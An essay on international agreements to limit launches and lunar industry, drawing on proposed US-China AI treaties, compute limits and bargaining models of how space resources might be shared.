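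The parties to the 1979 Moon Agreement promise to set up an international system for managing lunar resources when extraction "is about to become feasible", and to share the benefits equitably, but they left the details for later. The United States, the Soviet Union and China never signed. US campaigners for space settlement lobbied against the agreement because they feared it would discourage investment. Today it has only 17 parties, including the Netherlands, where ASML makes its lithography machines.

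The countries most likely to mine the Moon had the most to lose from an unspecified duty to share. A triggered agreement would probably have a better chance of winning their support if it stated the limits and shares in advance.

### What carries over from proposed AI treaties

Two detailed proposals for AI treaties show how a launch agreement might work. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains that both countries would control the supply of new chips, move nearly all existing ones into data centres the other can audit, and raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities.

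*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter agreement. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s provide (about $500,000 worth) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Because better algorithms can substitute for chips, the agreement would also restrict some AI research. The halt could last for decades.

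| Feature | Plan A | The 2025 draft | Whether it carries over to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The United States and China, with others following | A US-China council that could add members | Yes, since one American company and one Chinese contractor carried 92% of the mass launched in 2025 |
| Limit | A ceiling on AI capabilities that rises over time | Fixed limits on training, which members can revise | Partly, since tonnes are easy to count but reveal little about purpose |
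| Checks | Audits and monitoring equipment in data centres | Inspectors with continuing access to chips | Yes before launch, but access is much harder afterwards |
| Response to a breach | Each side can destroy the other's computing power | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Only while the offender still depends on Earth |

Launch is in some ways easier to govern than AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, points out that nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear signal, because radar can detect incoming missiles. Experts might never agree that a dangerous AI breakthrough was under way. A large unannounced launch towards the Moon would be almost as obvious as a missile, although its purpose might be unclear.

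The critique's main objection applies to both kinds of agreement. Plan A explains in detail how each country could inspect and destroy the other's computing power, but says little about how they would settle a disagreement before resorting to destruction. At one point in the scenario, the two presidents bargain and shout until they agree to ban a new training method. One of Plan A's creators replied that even this would be better than the current situation. A launch agreement would need a way to settle ordinary disputes, such as whether a larger furnace turns a research base into a factory. A panel could rule on such disputes within a fixed time, and the cargo would stay on Earth until it did.

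Mutual vulnerability carries over less well to space. Plan A would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so that each side could easily destroy the other's. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerability doesn't necessarily bring stability, and that countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would bargain for their own interests. Launch pads are already easy targets, so countries wouldn't have to expose them on purpose. But once a factory in space no longer needed supplies from Earth, it would survive the loss of every pad, and threatening the pads would no longer deter its owner.

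Both proposals also raise the problem of how quickly someone could break out of an agreement. In an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter suggested reducing chip production during a long halt, so that anyone who left would need longer to catch up. The same reasoning favours limits on rockets as well as flights, because a country with a large fleet in ordinary service could divert it to a forbidden project within months.

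Most of what others have reported from Plan A's supplement on governing space concerns the distant future. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the supplement warns that people who expect bargaining power to determine their share of space will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of reducing its risks. It suggests possibly releasing resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. Staged release would suit the control window fairly well, because a country that missed the first stage would know that most of the resources remained. But it would work only if someone could stop the first stage's winners from taking the rest.

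For expeditions to other stars, the supplement suggests sending a superintelligent guard on every probe to stop colonists from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea and argues for delaying the probes until people have agreed on what the guards should enforce. Punishing colonists across such distances would take far too long, so the rules and the means of enforcing them have to be on board at launch. The case for inspecting lunar cargo before launch is similar but weaker, because governments could still punish a lunar factory's owner by cutting off supplies, though only for a while.

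### What the leader and the laggard would accept

MacAskill argues that having 80% of a very large pie is much better than having an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. The two have the same expected size, so a leader who cares only about the average result would be indifferent. The argument depends on the leader disliking risk.

Suppose instead that a leader values a share of space by its square root, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as all of it. The certain 80% is then worth √0.8, or about 0.89, while the gamble is still worth 0.8. This leader would accept any certain share above 64%, because √0.64 is 0.8. A laggard with a 20% chance of winning and the same attitude to risk would accept any certain share above 4%. The table applies this reasoning to other cases, assuming that the winner takes everything and that both sides would keep the agreement.

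| Case | Least the leader accepts | Least the laggard accepts | Leader's share in a possible deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are risk-neutral, and the leader has an 80% chance | 80% | 20% | 80% only |
| The same, but a race would waste a tenth of the prize | 72% | 18% | 72% to 82% |
| Both are risk-averse, and the leader has an 80% chance | 64% | 4% | 64% to 96% |
| Both are risk-averse, and the leader has a 60% chance | 36% | 16% | 36% to 84% |
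| Both are risk-averse, and the leader has a 99% chance | 98% | 0.01% | 98% to 99.99% |
| Both are risk-averse, but the leader thinks it has a 95% chance and the laggard thinks it has 40% | 90% | 16% | None |

The square root is only one possible assumption, and a fairly mild one given the size of the prize. If each doubling of resources were worth the same amount, a leader sure of keeping as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun would accept a far smaller share. It would trade an 80% chance of getting a billion times that energy for a guaranteed 1.6% of the larger amount.

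Leaders who care about dominance would behave differently. If whichever side holds more than half of space would control the other, the leader should gladly take a guaranteed 80%. But the laggard would see no value in the other 20% and would prefer its one-in-five chance of winning. Sharing resources therefore works only if the laggard would be secure with the smaller share.

The laggard also needs enough confidence that the leader will keep its promise. If a broken promise would leave the laggard with nothing, the risk-averse laggard in the 80% case should accept a 20% share only if it thinks the leader is at least 45% likely to honour the deal. A risk-neutral laggard would need to be certain. Inspectors and control over chips could therefore matter as much as the size of the share.

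If the laggard refuses, it can race or try to disrupt the leader. A November 2026 podcast from Forethought discusses jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites as ways for rivals to fight an American attempt to lock them out of space. All of these are dangerous, but a laggard that expects to be shut out permanently might risk them, which gives the leader another reason to offer the laggard something.

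A risk-averse leader does best by signing while the outcome is still uncertain. It could wait in the hope of securing its lead and then offering less, but if 80% is an honest estimate of its chance of winning, it can't expect waiting to raise that estimate. Once the contest is decided, the winner has no selfish reason to share. Waiting until then therefore gives the leader an 80% chance of getting everything and a 20% chance of getting nothing, which is the gamble it wanted to avoid.

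The American lead may soon look too large for this argument to persuade Washington. The podcast discusses why Starship could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity. However, RAND finds that China's growing investment in space has been eroding America's military advantage from space. Launch capacity is also only part of the contest. The critique of Plan A notes that China leads in electricity, solar panels and industrial robots, and argues that China probably won't think it needs a deal to avoid falling behind.

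That mixture of strengths could make a bargain easier. If China might outgrow the United States on Earth but be outgrown in space, both have something to fear. For example, Washington could limit its lunar cargo in exchange for Beijing limiting its robot production. The podcast's participants think space could shape a grand bargain between the two countries even if no space race happens. But if both governments are overconfident, as in the table's last case, there may be no deal both would accept.

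### Free access, costs and deadlock over new law

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty makes space free for all states to explore and use without discrimination, and guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies. It doesn't oblige a country to sell launches to anyone else. The article grants these freedoms to states, so it gives a company no right to launch without a licence from its own government.

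Countries can agree to limit their own use of this freedom, so quotas and inspections among willing members would probably be lawful. Members could not impose the same limits on a country that hadn't agreed. A jointly owned launch body would raise the most serious conflict if it tried to stop outsiders from flying their own rockets. It could avoid that conflict by offering membership to everyone on fair terms and withholding its members' launches and chips from those who stayed out.

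The harm to useful activity would depend mainly on where the limits began. Nearly all cargo today stays in Earth orbit, so rules for the Moon and beyond would hardly affect communications, weather forecasting or navigation. Inspectors could check cargo while it waited at the launch site, which would cost far less than delaying each flight. A joint monopoly on transport could be much more expensive, because it would have little reason to cut its prices.

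In the slower version of the model by Metzger and colleagues, 12 tonnes of landed equipment is enough to start a lunar industry. A tonnage limit strict enough to prevent this would also rule out almost any permanent base, which would hurt lunar science. Quotas are therefore better for slowing an industry that still imports most of its machinery, and inspectors would have to look for the starter equipment.

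A new worldwide treaty is unlikely soon. The United Nations committee that drafts space law works by consensus and has produced no treaty since the Moon Agreement. The United States and China are also recruiting countries for rival lunar programmes. The Stimson Center's *The Multi-Aligned in Orbital Space* notes that China set up an organisation in 2023 to coordinate its programme. Ari, in *Race for Space Law*, sees the two countries competing to write the rules as well as to land people on the Moon.

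Even the existing treaty is hard to enforce because, as the Stimson Center notes, it has no mechanism for settling disputes. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their AI agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. The United States and China could likewise start by exchanging cargo declarations, then invite observers, and only later accept limits. This approach would not need worldwide consensus at the start, but the early stages might take up most of the control window.

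### Answering a breach in time

Cutting off Earth-made inputs can stop an off-world industry only if others detect the breach and decide what to do early enough for the offender's stocks to run out before the industry becomes self-sufficient.

Suppose it takes a year to realise that a lunar research base has become a growing factory. If governments then need two and a half years to agree, as long as the United States took to stop India's engine deal, and the factory has three years of spare parts, the cut-off takes effect after six and a half years. That is soon enough if self-sufficiency is 15 years away, but too late if AI has shortened that to four. If inspectors found the problem within a month and suppliers had agreed in advance to stop deliveries within another month, the total would fall to just over three years. Also limiting the factory to one year of spare parts would cut the total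 to about 14 months.

Agreeing in advance how to respond to a violation matters more than setting a slightly lower quota. The agreement could automatically require members to stop supplying an offender unless a large majority voted to continue. Governments would dislike giving up that decision. A false alarm could also strand a harmless base, so the cut-off should exempt whatever the people there need to survive.

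MacAskill hopes that repeated dealings will deter countries from cheating, because each can respond to the other's cheating in the next round. This could work for annual launch quotas while neither side can gain much from a single breach. It would work much less well near the self-sufficiency threshold, where one successful breach might leave the other side no chance to respond. Inspections should become stricter as an industry learns to make its own parts, even if its imports are falling.

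The main suppliers could probably stop a company or a small state from seizing space resources by promptly refusing to supply it. The United States and China can each launch their own cargo, so foreign suppliers could slow them but couldn't stop them from launching. An agreement between the two would therefore depend on each wanting it to continue, and the best time to give them reasons to want that is while both still have something to lose.
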